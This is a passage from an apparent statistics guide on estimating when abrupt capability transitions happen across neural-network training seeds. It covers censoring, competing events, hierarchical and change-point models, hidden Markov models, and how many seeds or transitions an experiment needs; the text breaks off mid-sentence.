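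In a small sample, a flat stretch can also look convincing at one cutoff but not at a later one. In a trial with 48 patients, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found good support for a cure model when they cut the data off at one year, but little support when they used all 1.6 years of follow-up. They suspect that the hospital recorded events less consistently after the first year.

### No transitions in ten runs

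A strong intervention may leave no onsets at all in the treated arm. There is then nothing from which to estimate S_u, and only the count remains. If each run has probability p of learning by the horizon, the chance that none of n runs learns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.025 gives the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval:

p_max = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

| Runs, none of which learned | Upper limit on the chance of learning by the horizon |
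| --- | --- |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 7% |

Even if ten out of ten runs fail, the intervention could therefore still let almost a third of runs learn in time. The limit applies only to learning by the horizon.

Converting the result into a delay requires assumptions about the onsets. Suppose control onsets are log-normal with a median of 10,000 steps and σ = 0.33, the horizon is 50,000 steps, and the intervention multiplies every onset by the same factor.

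| Delay | Chance that a run learns by step 50,000 | Chance that 0 of 10 learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fivefold | 50% | 0.1% |
| Sixfold | 29% | 3% |
| Eightfold | 8% | 45% |
| Tenfold | 1.8% | 83.5% |

The upper limit of 31% corresponds to a 5.9-fold delay. Under these assumptions, 0 of 10 is good evidence that the intervention delays learning by at least that much. But a tenfold delay would produce the same result about five times out of six, so the experiment can hardly distinguish a delay that long from prevention. Delays of this size happen, as in the weight-norm experiment described earlier.

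Training for longer helps much more than adding seeds. If the transition were delayed tenfold, the chance of seeing no onset in ten runs of 100,000 steps would be only 0.1%. With 100 runs at the original horizon, it would still be 17%, even though that experiment takes five times as many training steps in total.

### Runs that end some other way

In some runs, training diverges or the network collapses into useless output instead of staying flat. Statisticians call this a competing event, meaning an outcome that prevents the event of interest. Treating a diverged run as right-censored assumes that it would otherwise have learned at the same rate as the others, which is doubtful if the same instability affects both learning and divergence.

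The cumulative incidence, the share of all runs that have actually learned by step t, avoids this assumption:

I(t) = sum over all onsets tᵢ ≤ t of Ŝ(tᵢ−) × dᵢ/nᵢ.

Here Ŝ(tᵢ−) is the share of runs that had neither learned nor diverged just before tᵢ, and dᵢ and nᵢ mean the same as in the Kaplan–Meier estimate. In an invented experiment, every divergence happens at step 3,000 and every onset at step 5,000.

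| Arm | Diverged | Learned | Unfinished | Learned, with divergence as censoring | Cumulative incidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 40% |
| Treated | 6 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 20% |

In each arm, half of the runs that didn't diverge learned. The intervention halved the number of runs that learned by making training unstable, and there was no sign that it affected learning in stable runs. A report should include both columns, because a reader could conclude from the first alone that the intervention did nothing, or from the second alone that it blocked the capability itself.

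Cure models are harder to interpret when there are competing events, because a run can fail to learn for more than one reason. Maller and colleagues left the question of sufficient follow-up in this setting to future research.

A network may also learn to solve the task with a different mechanism. This is a competing event only if it prevents the original transition, and even then the network may acquire some or all of the capability. The onset of a mechanism and the onset of the capability therefore need to be recorded separately.

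### Suppressing attention to grammar

The BERT experiment by Chen and colleagues did record both the attention to grammatically related words and the grammatical ability that normally follows it. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a text. To suppress the attention, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words),

with λ above zero. They trained three seeds per arm and tested grammar with pairs of sentences, of which the network should prefer the grammatical one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the averages after 100,000 steps, with standard errors for the grammar scores.

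| Suppression | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.77 | 74% ± 2 |
| Throughout training | 2.02 | 67% ± 3 |
| First 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% ± 1 |

Continuous suppression clearly made word prediction worse. The evidence that it hurt grammar is weaker. Chen and colleagues report a significant drop in a one-sided test, but the rounded figures give a 95% interval of about −4 to 18 percentage points for the drop. The suppressed networks also still scored well above 50% on grammar, so they had some grammatical ability without the usual attention pattern.

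The networks trained with grammatical attention suppressed seem to have found a partial replacement for it. Their loss fell abruptly at around step 6,000, well before the ordinary transition. Chen and colleagues infer that a different strategy competes with grammatical attention and develops sooner when the penalty suppresses it. They also acknowledge that the network eventually finds other ways to represent some of the capabilities that normally depend on grammatical attention.

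The attention pattern is expected to stay absent while a penalty acts directly on it, so removing the penalty is a better test of whether the network has lost the ability to develop the pattern. After brief suppression, the transition came sooner than usual and was larger. After longer suppression, it came later and was weaker, and eventually no clear rise appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that a network can't go through the grammatical transition after the alternative one.

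This is much better evidence for lasting prevention than continuous suppression alone, but a transition delayed past the last comparison would also appear to have been prevented. Chen and colleagues compared the networks at step 100,000 and again 50,000 steps after suppression ended, so they would have missed any later transition. If none of three runs made the transition by then, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a transition by that point is 71%. The consistent timing in ordinary runs makes a chance result less plausible, but it doesn't show how widely onsets vary after suppression.

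### What an average over non-responders hides

The average grammar score of 67% doesn't show how the individual networks scored. Scores of 62%, 67% and 72% would give that mean and standard error, but so would 73%, 64% and 64%. In the second case, one network would have almost matched the ordinary average.

An average can describe individuals badly, as a study of honeybees shows. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* (Pamir, Szyszka et al., 2014) analysed 3,298 bees trained to associate a stimulus, usually an odour, with sugar. A bee that has learned extends its proboscis before the sugar arrives. The average response rate rises over several trials and levels off well below 100%, which looks like gradual and incomplete learning.

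Most individual bees behaved differently. Of those that ever responded during standard training, 54% first did so on the second trial, after a single pairing of odour and sugar. Once a bee had responded, it did so in about 86% of later trials. But about 21.5% of bees never responded, and Pamir and colleagues found that the peak of the average curve was close to

response rate after the first response × (1 − share of non-responders).

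With these averages, the formula gives 0.864 × 0.785, or 68%. That figure describes neither the responders nor the non-responders.

Pamir and colleagues also shuffled the responses among the bees within each trial. This left the average learning curve unchanged but sharply reduced the number of bees that never responded. Two populations with very different individuals can therefore have the same average curve.

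Treatments can change both the share of bees that learn and how reliably those bees respond. When trials were 30 seconds apart, 33% of bees never responded, and the others responded in 53% of trials after their first response. With 15 minutes between trials, the figures were 19% and 78%. The average curve alone can't show how much of the improvement came from more bees learning and how much from more reliable responses.

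The same is true of an average over training runs. If 60% of runs learn and score 90%, while the rest score zero, the mean is 54%. An intervention that lowers the mean to 45% could have reduced the share of runs that learn to 50%, or reduced the score of those runs to 75%. The two-cluster outcomes described earlier make this a practical concern.

"Non-responder" also describes only behaviour during the trials. In later memory tests, an average of 24% of the bees that had never responded in training did respond. Some of these responses may not reflect learning, since the non-responders in one experiment distinguished the trained odour poorly from a new one. But a few bees may have learned on the last trial, or learned without showing it, so even here the observed share of non-responders may not be the share that can't learn.

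### From "suppressed" to "prevented"

An ordinary experiment can support the modest claim that a transition was suppressed up to step 50,000. The control runs should learn well before that step, and few or none of the treated runs should learn by then, under a criterion and horizon chosen in advance. The claim should come with the number of runs, the upper limit on the chance of learning, and a separate count of runs that diverged or collapsed. If 0 of 10 treated runs learn by step 50,000, for example, the upper limit is 31%.

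No number of flat runs can establish that a transition was suppressed, because it could still happen after the runs end. Training for much longer without a transition makes suppression more plausible, provided that the network can still change. If the learning rate has fallen almost to zero, the curve may be flat only because of the schedule. Tracking a quantity that changes before the transition, such as the loss on relevant examples or the weight norm, also helps. If that quantity is still approaching the value at which control runs learn, the transition is more likely to be late than suppressed.

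Removing the intervention instead tests whether its effect lasts. If the capability then appears, the intervention blocked it only while active. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studies language models in which a change to the loss suppresses the copying of earlier text throughout training. Such an experiment can show what a model learns without copying, but not whether copying would appear once the suppression ended. The same paper describes earlier work on a language model with 3 million parameters, in which giving some tokens more or less weight could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it.

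The strongest evidence that a transition is suppressed rather than late comes from knowing why the network can't learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses an experiment by Olsson and colleagues on in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Standard one-layer models never developed this ability. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, one-layer models did develop it, and deeper models made the transition earlier than before. This result is much better evidence of a structural obstacle than a long flat curve.

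## When does a hierarchical model help?

Most of the worked examples so far treat runs as independent draws, but real experiments usually have more structure. Several seeds share a data split, several splits belong to one task, and each seed produces many checkpoints, each tested on many questions. A hierarchical model estimates how much of the variation comes from each level. It helps most when individual onsets are hard to locate or when many tasks have only a few seeds each, but it can't make up for a shortage of seeds.

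### Counting one seed many times

Statisticians speak of pseudoreplication when an analysis treats repeated measurements of one unit as independent evidence. Suppose onsets vary between data splits with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, and between seeds on the same split with a standard deviation of 1,000. An arm has four splits with ten seeds on each. The standard error of its mean onset is

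√(2,000²/4 + 1,000²/40) ≈ 1,010 steps.

Treating the 40 runs as independent would give about 350 steps, when the true figure is almost three times as large. Running ten times as many seeds on the same four splits would only reduce the true figure to about 1,000. If both arms use the same splits, the differences between splits cancel out in the comparison, unless the intervention works better on some splits than on others.

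Treating checkpoints as independent can inflate the evidence much more than this. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tracks two properties of a network's internal representations every 100 steps in five seeds. Their correlation averages −0.82, with a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶⁸, which is roughly what results from treating about 145 checkpoints in each run as independent. But neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. The consistency across seeds is better evidence. All five correlations lie between −0.86 and −0.76, which makes a negative correlation in this setup very believable without such a small p-value.

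The same mistake can occur with resampling. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) studies models trained on long-term records of people and households, with five seeds per condition. When the analysis averaged over seeds first and resampled only the households, one effect of +0.0037 had a 95% interval of +0.0004 to +0.0075. That interval accounts for variation among households but treats the five trained models as fixed. Resampling seeds as well, to account for variation between training runs, widened the interval to −0.0031 to +0.0128, and the paper reports the result as null.

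### A thousand shuffles within three seeds

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tested whether small language models learn grammar first for phrases they have seen. They trained a 60-million-parameter model with three seeds for 2,000 steps and tested it every 100 steps on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A pair counted as exposed if its key phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text. The lag is the number of steps between exposed pairs reaching 80% accuracy and unexposed pairs reaching it.

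For each seed, Muckatira and colleagues shuffled the pairs between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculated the lag each time. If c shuffles gave a lag at least as long as the real one, the p-value was (c + 1)/1,001, so it could not fall below about 0.001. The table shows their results for four grammatical phenomena. The last column is an ordinary 95% interval for the mean of the three lags, treated as a sample of three.

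| Phenomenon | Lags in the three seeds | p-values within seeds | Mean lag across seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun | 500, 200, 100 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.087 | 267 (−250 to 780) |
| Subject and verb | 500, 300, 400 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 400 (150 to 650) |
| Irregular participles | 500, 600, 500 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 | 533 (390 to 680) |
| "There" constructions | 500, 400, 400 | 0.024, 0.030, 0.002 | 433 (290 to 580) |

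A shuffle tests whether an arbitrary grouping of the sentence pairs would produce such a lag in a given trained network, while the interval estimates the average lag over many new seeds. In the first row, two seeds have very small p-values, but the lags differ so much that the interval includes zero. The intervals in the last two rows are slightly too narrow, because every lag is a multiple of 100 steps.

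More shuffles would make the within-seed p-values more precise but would give no information about other seeds. Shuffling also can't show that exposure caused the lag, because nobody assigned phrases to the training text at random, and the phrases that appear in it may contain more common words.

Unfinished learning also led Muckatira and colleagues to exclude some results. For a fifth phenomenon, the lags were 300 and 900 steps in two seeds, but in the third seed the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. They left that seed out of the test, although its lag could be the longest of the three. They also dropped four phenomena because the average for the unexposed pairs never reached 80%, though in one it peaked at 79.8%. A model that treated these lags as right-censored could have kept the seed and all four phenomena.

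### A random change-point model

A random change-point model describes every run's curve and the differences between runs at the same time. In one version, the score of run i at step t is

b + (fᵢ − b) × G(sᵢ(log t − θᵢ)) + noise,

where b is the score from guessing, fᵢ is the run's final level, sᵢ is its sharpness, and θᵢ is the logarithm of its onset, here the midpoint of the rise. G(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The log onset has its own equation:

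θᵢ = μ + βxᵢ + task effect + split effect + eᵢ.

As before, xᵢ is 1 for a treated run and 0 for a control, so exp(β) is the time ratio. The split effects and the leftover differences between seeds, eᵢ, each follow a normal distribution with its own standard deviation, which the model estimates. The sharpness and the final level vary between runs in the same way.

Some runs never learn. Their share πᵢ can depend on the intervention too:

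log[πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] = α + δxᵢ.

The likelihood of a run's scores then combines both possibilities:

πᵢ × P(scores if the run stays at b) + (1 − πᵢ) × P(scores if the run learns),

where the second probability is an average over all the onsets, sharpnesses and final levels that the run might have. With a further coefficient for the intervention's effect on sharpness, the model has separate terms for a delay, a loss of learners and a slower rise. Because the curve uses log t, two runs with the same sharpness can rise over different numbers of steps. A run that learns twice as late also takes twice as long to climb.

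Psychologists have built close relatives of this model for human data. In Lock, Kohli and Bose (2017), in *Detecting Multiple Random Changepoints in Bayesian Piecewise Growth Mixture Models*, each person's curve consists of straight lines joined at change points:

score = β₀ + β₁t + Σ βₖ₊₁ × max(t − λₖ, 0) + noise.

In Lock and colleagues' model, each change point λₖ is normally distributed across people, as are the slopes. They suggest that many learning curves have two change points, one where progress speeds up and one where it levels off. That pattern would suit abrupt learning well, since the distance between the change points measures how quickly a run learned. The model also estimates the number of change points and allows for several hidden classes of people. In a training experiment, the classes could represent seeds that learn early and seeds that learn late.

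*A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (Wallin and Bhaktha, 2026) models how long a person takes over each question in a computerised test, with a possible shift at some unknown question. To allow for people who don't change at all, the model includes "no change" as a possible value of the change point, with a probability that depends on the person's general speed. The fitted model gives each person a probability for each possible change point, including no change.

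The same method suits training runs with flat curves, but "no change" means only that no change occurred during the test. As with a cure model, concluding that a run would never change requires an assumption about very late onsets.

### Partial pooling

When an experiment covers many tasks, one could estimate the effect on each task separately or give all tasks a single common effect. A hierarchical model does something in between, called partial pooling. If the average delay on task j is dⱼ, from nⱼ matched pairs of runs, the estimate for that task is

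wⱼdⱼ + (1 − wⱼ)m, with wⱼ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/nⱼ).

Here m is the average delay over all tasks, τ is the standard deviation of the true delay across tasks, and σ is the standard deviation of the delay across matched pairs on the same task.

Suppose an intervention delays learning by 3,000 steps on average, τ is 2,000 and σ is 3,000. On one task, the observed delay is 9,000 steps. The number of pairs determines how much of that delay we should believe.

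| Matched pairs on the task | Weight on the task's own data | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 4,800 |
| 2 | 47% | 5,800 |
| 5 | 69% | 7,100 |
| 20 | 90% | 8,400 |

With one pair, a 9,000-step delay is more likely to be an ordinary effect plus chance than a real effect of that size. A hierarchical model is especially useful for someone who has tried an intervention on thirty tasks and wants to know where it works best, because the largest raw estimate will usually be too large.

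Partial pooling can also hide a real exception. If the intervention delays one unusual task by 9,000 steps, the estimate from two pairs will tend to be thousands of steps too low. The method starts by assuming that the tasks are interchangeable, which is a poor assumption if, say, 29 of them are modular arithmetic and one is language modelling. Adding a term for the kind of task helps, but a single language task has no others of its kind to be pooled with.

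### Shared effects in survival models

Survival models can include the same kind of structure. In a shared frailty model, each split multiplies the hazard of all its runs by an unobserved factor u:

h(t) = u × h₀(t) × exp(βx).

The factor u varies from split to split, usually with an average of 1. A split with a large u is easy, and its runs tend to learn early. The term "frailty" comes from medicine, where the event is often death.

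Leaving out the frailty makes the interval too narrow and can also make a constant effect appear to change over time. Suppose half of the splits are easy, with a hazard of 0.4 per 1,000 steps, and half are hard, with a hazard of 0.1. The intervention halves the hazard on every split throughout training. Without frailty in the model, the pooled hazard ratio starts at 0.5, rises to 0.63 at step 5,000 and 0.68 at step 10,000, then falls back to 0.57 at step 20,000. It rises because the control runs on easy splits learned first, so for a while the remaining control runs were mostly on hard splits, while the treated arm still had many runs on easy ones.

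The time ratio does not have this problem here. Halving a constant hazard doubles every onset time, so the time ratio is exactly 2 for the easy splits, the hard splits and all splits combined. This is another reason to put the split effects on log onset, as the random change-point model does.

A log-rank test that compares arms within each split, as Peto and colleagues did for hospitals, also accounts for differences between splits and doesn't need a distribution for u. It works well when each split has several runs in both arms. Frailty models are more useful when many splits have only one or two runs, or when some splits appear in only one arm. When splits appear in only one arm, much of the comparison is between different splits, and its precision depends on the number of splits.

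### When two stages are enough

The simpler alternative is to estimate each run's onset first and then compare the arms as if those onsets were exact. A joint model does both at once and allows for the uncertainty in each onset, but this often makes only a tiny difference to the result.

Hampton and colleagues tested their 960 runs every 200 epochs. If an onset is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests, rounding it up to the next test adds an error with a standard deviation of 200/√12, or about 58 epochs. Like the location errors in the earlier change-point example, this error is negligible beside the spread between seeds, which is thousands of epochs. Rounding also makes onsets look about 100 epochs too late on average, but this delay cancels in the difference between arms. Rounding could matter when comparing two recipes that both learn before epoch 1,000.

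The joint approach gains much more when some onsets are very uncertain. Suppose onset varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps, and an arm has ten runs. Five onsets have a measurement error of 300 steps, and the other five, from runs with few checkpoints and small tests, have an error of 3,000. The plain average of the ten onsets has a standard error of about 745 steps. Giving more weight to the well-measured runs reduces it to about 443. A plain average would need almost three times as many runs to match that.

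A second stage that weights each onset by its precision would achieve the same gain without a joint model. If wide checkpoint spacing is the only difficulty, a survival model for interval-censored onsets is enough. A joint model is worth the extra complexity when the first stage can't summarise a run with one onset and one error. For example, a run may have climbed to 40% accuracy when training stopped. With a 90% threshold it is right-censored, but its curve suggests that the onset was close. Another run may have a small jump that could be a transition or noise. The joint model can give the jump a 60% probability of being a transition, whereas a two-stage analysis has to count it or drop it.

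These gains depend on whether the model has the right curve shape and accounts for correlation between checkpoints, as in change-point detection. Running the two-stage analysis as well takes little extra compute, and if its results differ greatly from the hierarchical model's, that is a good reason to look at the individual curves.

### Hidden Markov models across seeds

Unlike random change-point models, hidden Markov models can divide training into phases without a score to track. They assign each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states. Each state has typical values for the measured quantities and fixed probabilities of moving to other states at the next checkpoint.

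In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted one of these models to each of several tasks, using training runs from 40 seeds per task. At each checkpoint, they measured 14 properties of the weights, such as their norm and variance. In modular addition, some seeds went straight from the initial state to the generalised state, while others passed through one or two additional states and learned later. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning.

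On an image-classification task, all 40 seeds followed the same path. When Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilise training, the seeds split between two paths. Twenty-nine seeds took a path with an average convergence time of 3,530 steps, and twelve took one with an average of 7,260 (one seed took both). A hierarchical model with a single bell curve for the onsets would describe these runs poorly. Conversely, in modular addition, adding a normalisation layer and using smaller batches made learning about 30 times faster and left a single path.

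The share of time that a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variation in convergence time on modular addition. This relationship is partly true by construction, because the calculation covers the whole run and a run that learns late has less time left for the final state. Hu and colleagues say that they are not forecasting. The forks are more informative because they suggest where slow and fast seeds begin to differ.

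van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 more Pythia runs, bringing five model sizes to ten seeds each, and fitted a five-state model at each size. Almost every run went through the states in order. The exceptions were two seeds of the largest model, with 410 million parameters, whose loss spiked and whose performance dropped. Those two runs left the usual path long before their scores fell.

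At that size, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final performance, mostly because it separated the two bad seeds from the other eight. At the other sizes, it explained between 3% and 75%. With ten seeds and five shares of time that must add up to one, the average would be 44% even if the states were unrelated to performance. A reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method couldn't have saved much computing time.

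The same runs show a weakness of hidden Markov models for studying timing. If the chance of leaving a state is the same at every checkpoint, the standard deviation of the time spent there is about equal to the mean. In the smallest Pythia model, the second state lasted about 33,000 steps on average, from step 5,000 to step 38,000, so a constant chance of leaving would imply a standard deviation of almost 33,000 steps. But the two boundaries varied between seeds by only about 700 and 3,500 steps. A hidden Markov model can still label the checkpoints well, because the measurements show which state a run is in. It would be a poor choice for predicting how long a phase lasts or calculating how many seeds an experiment needs.

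Semi-Markov models give each state its own distribution of durations. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* (Bruijns, Lau and colleagues, 2025) applied one to 134 mice that learned to report which side of a screen showed a pattern. In this model, new states capture sudden changes in behaviour, and existing states can drift gradually between sessions. Most mice went through three stages of understanding the task, at very different speeds.

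Bruijns and colleagues had enough data to fit each mouse separately, with an average of about 14,800 trials per mouse. Separate fits let each individual have its own states, but the analyst must then match those states across individuals before comparing groups. Fitting all the runs together avoids that step.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used a joint fit to compare interventions. They trained small Pythia models on the same text in four orders, one random and three sorted by different measures of vocabulary. At the smallest size, they fitted one five-state model to all four arms. The arms went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in them. Sorting by word frequency lengthened one phase, and the other two sorted orders lengthened the next.

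This is a natural way to test whether an intervention changes the path of training or only its pace. The evidence about pace is still thin because there are only three seeds per order. The random arm also appears to have used a single shuffle of the text. If its three seeds shared that shuffle, they show how training varies between runs on the same order, not between random orders. The states describe the weights, so a longer phase doesn't necessarily mean that any capability appeared later.

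### What three seeds can't tell a model

A hierarchical model has to estimate the spread between seeds, and three seeds provide very little data for that. Suppose three runs learn at exactly 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps, and we use the default prior of Lock and colleagues, under which every standard deviation up to a quarter of the observed period is equally likely. The estimated standard deviation is about 2,800 steps if the runs stopped at step 20,000, and about 5,300 if they continued to step 100,000.

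The onsets are the same in both cases, and all three runs had learned by step 12,000. Only the prior differs, because a longer period allows larger values. With twenty runs and the same observed spread, the estimate would be about 2,150 steps in either case. Earlier experiments on the same task can give a small study a better prior. A report should then give the result under at least one other prior, so readers can see how much of the answer came from the data.

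Bootstrapping needs no prior, but it doesn't make up for having few seeds. Three seeds give only ten distinct resamples, because order doesn't matter, compared with 35 for four seeds and 92,378 for ten. With three seeds, all three draws pick the lowest value 1 time in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval for the mean runs from the lowest value to the highest. For three draws from any continuous distribution, that range contains the true median only 75% of the time.

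Li (2026) withdrew an inference for this reason. In *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, Li measured how many updates a network takes to move a set distance from its starting weights. This is an event time, like an onset, and Li summarised it by its restricted mean up to 1,000 updates. One group of runs drew a new batch at every update, while the other kept the same batch for four updates on average. Each network had only three or four training seeds, but Li continued training from each seed 32 times per group.

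In one small network, reusing batches roughly halved the restricted mean (ratio 0.52). The mean fell in all four seeds, and an interval from resampling both seeds and continuations was entirely below 1, but an ordinary interval based on the four seeds ran from 0.17 to 1.58. For a larger network with three seeds, a similar comparison gave an interval of 0.47 to 1.33, and correcting for the 16 comparisons in that experiment widened this to 0.09 to 6.77.

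Li now presents the resampling intervals as descriptions of these seeds, without claims of significance. Li also dropped a sign test that pooled results across networks and comparisons, because results that share starting networks are not independent. More continuations per seed would not have solved the problem.

Training more seeds helped. Li trained 32 new seeds for each of two networks and counted each seed once, even when training continued from it several times. Reusing batches shortened the restricted mean in all 32 seeds of both networks, from an average of 254 updates to 109 in one and from 212 to 88 in the other. After correction for four comparisons, the lower limit on the share of seeds in which reuse would shorten the restricted mean is still 85%. Calculating this limit requires no model of how seeds vary, but it covers only the direction of the effect, so the average size must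 be estimated separately.

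## How many seeds are enough?

The number of seeds an experiment needs depends mainly on the size of the shift it has to detect and how much onsets vary between seeds. The usual target is 80% power at the 5% significance level, meaning that a real shift of that size would give p < 0.05 in four out of five experiments. With too few seeds, some tests cannot give p < 0.05 whatever the results.

### The smallest possible p-value

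With n runs per arm, the smallest two-sided p-value a permutation test can produce is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n.

With matched pairs, the test swaps the labels within each pair, which gives 2ⁿ assignments and a smallest p-value of 2/2ⁿ. The sign test, which counts only the pairs where the treated run learned later, has the same minimum.

| Runs per arm, or matched pairs | Smallest p, separate arms | Smallest p, matched pairs |
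| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

A two-sided permutation test cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.05 with three runs per arm or with five matched pairs. A t-test has no such limit, but it assumes that the data are roughly normal, which nobody can check with three or five runs. Testing several interventions calls for a stricter threshold. With four interventions, the Bonferroni correction lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0125, so four runs per arm are no longer enough for the permutation test.

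Comparisons of three runs with three rarely come close to the smallest possible p-value. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured what it calls behavioural dependence. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the first objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the second. Every run differed significantly from its own controls, but the effect changed sign between seeds with the first objective. Of the 20 ways to assign the six results to two groups of three, ten give a difference in means at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.50.

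A p-value at its lower limit also doesn't show how large an effect is. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared networks with and without memory on a small navigation task. In several comparisons of ten matched pairs, one network did better on all ten seeds, so p was 0.002 each time, but the differences in success rate ranged from 4.5 to 34.1 percentage points.

A test can have enough data to make a significant result possible but not likely. *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* (2026) studies tests that compare an intervention's actual start date with other dates on which it could have started. In one set of simulations, a significant result first became possible with 20 candidate dates, but 50% power required 40. Similarly, if an intervention delays learning by 50% and onsets have a coefficient of variation of about 34%, a t-test on five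 runs per arm detects the delay only about 40% of the time.

### Detecting a shift in log onset times

Suppose the natural logarithm of the onset is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in both arms. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two average log onsets has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). The estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. The true difference is the logarithm of the time ratio, so

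n per arm = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / (ln time ratio)² = 15.7σ² / (ln time ratio)².

With σ = 0.33, this gives 10.4 runs per arm for a time ratio of 1.5 and 34.3 for a ratio of 1.25. The table rounds each result up, so these become 11 and 35.

| σ | 25% delay | 50% delay | Doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.33 | 35 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.39 | 48 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 316 | 96 | 33 |

A σ of 0.18 matches the grokking runs with a CV of 18%, and 0.39 roughly matches the estimated CV of 40% for reward hacking. Detecting a speedup takes as many runs as detecting a slowdown by the same factor. If the arms have different spreads, the sum of their variances replaces 2σ². Matching seeds can reduce all these run counts.

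The formula treats σ as known. When σ is estimated from the same runs, a t-test needs about one more run per arm than the formula gives, and a Mann–Whitney test needs about 5% more runs than the t-test if the log onsets are normal. The correction matters most in the smallest experiments. Where the table gives two runs per arm, a t-test needs three, and a permutation test needs at least four because its p-value can't get small enough with fewer.

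The onset criterion can affect the number of runs needed more than anything else in the formula. In the 30-seed grokking experiment described earlier, σ was about 0.18 when the criterion was 95% accuracy. At 99% accuracy, nine runs had very late onsets, and the published group means imply a σ of roughly 1. Detecting a 50% delay would take about five runs per arm, after the correction, with the 95% criterion and nearly 100 with the 99% criterion.

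Testing four interventions with a Bonferroni correction increases the number of runs needed per arm by about 42%. Aiming for 90% power instead of 80% adds about 34%.

Showing that an intervention doesn't shift the onset usually takes more runs than showing that it does. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends choosing a margin in advance and checking that the whole 95% interval lies inside it. If the true time ratio is 1 and the margin is 25% either way on the ratio scale, an 80% chance of success requires

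n per arm = 21.0σ² / (ln 1.25)²,

which is 46 runs for σ = 0.33.

### Counting transitions instead of runs

For the log-rank test, the number that matters is how many transitions the experiment observes. While the two arms have equal numbers of runs waiting, each transition adds about ¼ to the variance V in the earlier worked example. After D transitions, the estimated log hazard ratio therefore has a standard error of about √(4/D). Setting the true log hazard ratio equal to 2.80 standard errors gives Schoenfeld's formula for equal arms:

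D = 31.4 / (ln hazard ratio)².

This is the total for both arms: 66 transitions for a hazard ratio of 2 or ½, and 27 for a ratio of 3 or ⅓. In the earlier example with twelve runs, the estimated hazard ratio was 0.32, which would need 25 transitions. The experiment had eight transitions, so its power was only about 36% even if that estimate was exactly right.

The number of runs needed is the number of transitions needed divided by the share of runs expected to learn before the horizon, because the other runs add no transitions. In *Association of antiretroviral regimen changes and tuberculosis preventive therapy with all-cause mortality*, detecting the expected hazard ratio of 2.28 required 46 deaths, but the study needed 302 patients because only about 15% of them were likely to die during it.

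If half of all training runs learn before the horizon, 66 transitions require 132 runs. If a longer horizon lets 90% learn, 74 runs are enough. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* extends the calculation to studies in which another event can happen first. A training run can diverge before it learns, so the expected share of runs that learn must allow for divergence.

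Detecting a small effect on the hazard takes a very large number of events. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* plans a heart-failure trial with a hazard ratio of about 0.85, which needs 1,156 events for 80% power. But a large delay can also produce a modest hazard ratio, depending on how onsets are distributed. As the earlier comparison of units showed, a 50% delay gives a hazard ratio of 0.67 if the hazard is constant, but 0.13 if onsets follow a Weibull distribution with a CV of 23%. Detecting the delay would take 191 transitions in the first case and about 8 in the second.

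The figure of 8 is too optimistic. When the hazard ratio is far from 1, one arm soon runs out of waiting runs, and each later transition adds less than ¼ to the variance. For a ratio r, a more cautious approximation is

D = 7.85 × [(r + 1) / (r − 1)]².

It gives 71 transitions instead of 66 for a ratio of 2, 32 instead of 27 for a ratio of 3, and 14 instead of 8 for the Weibull example.

Both formulas also assume a constant hazard ratio, which is unusual in grokking. Tests that can handle a changing ratio have less power when the ratio is constant. *An approach to trial design and analysis* describes one such test and finds that, in this case, it needs about 20% more events than the log-rank test. For a hazard ratio of 0.75 and 90% power, it needs 613 events instead of 509. That increase seems reasonable when nobody knows how the intervention will act over time.

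### A change in the share that learns

If an intervention reduces the share of runs that learn by the horizon from p₁ to p₂, the number of runs required is approximately

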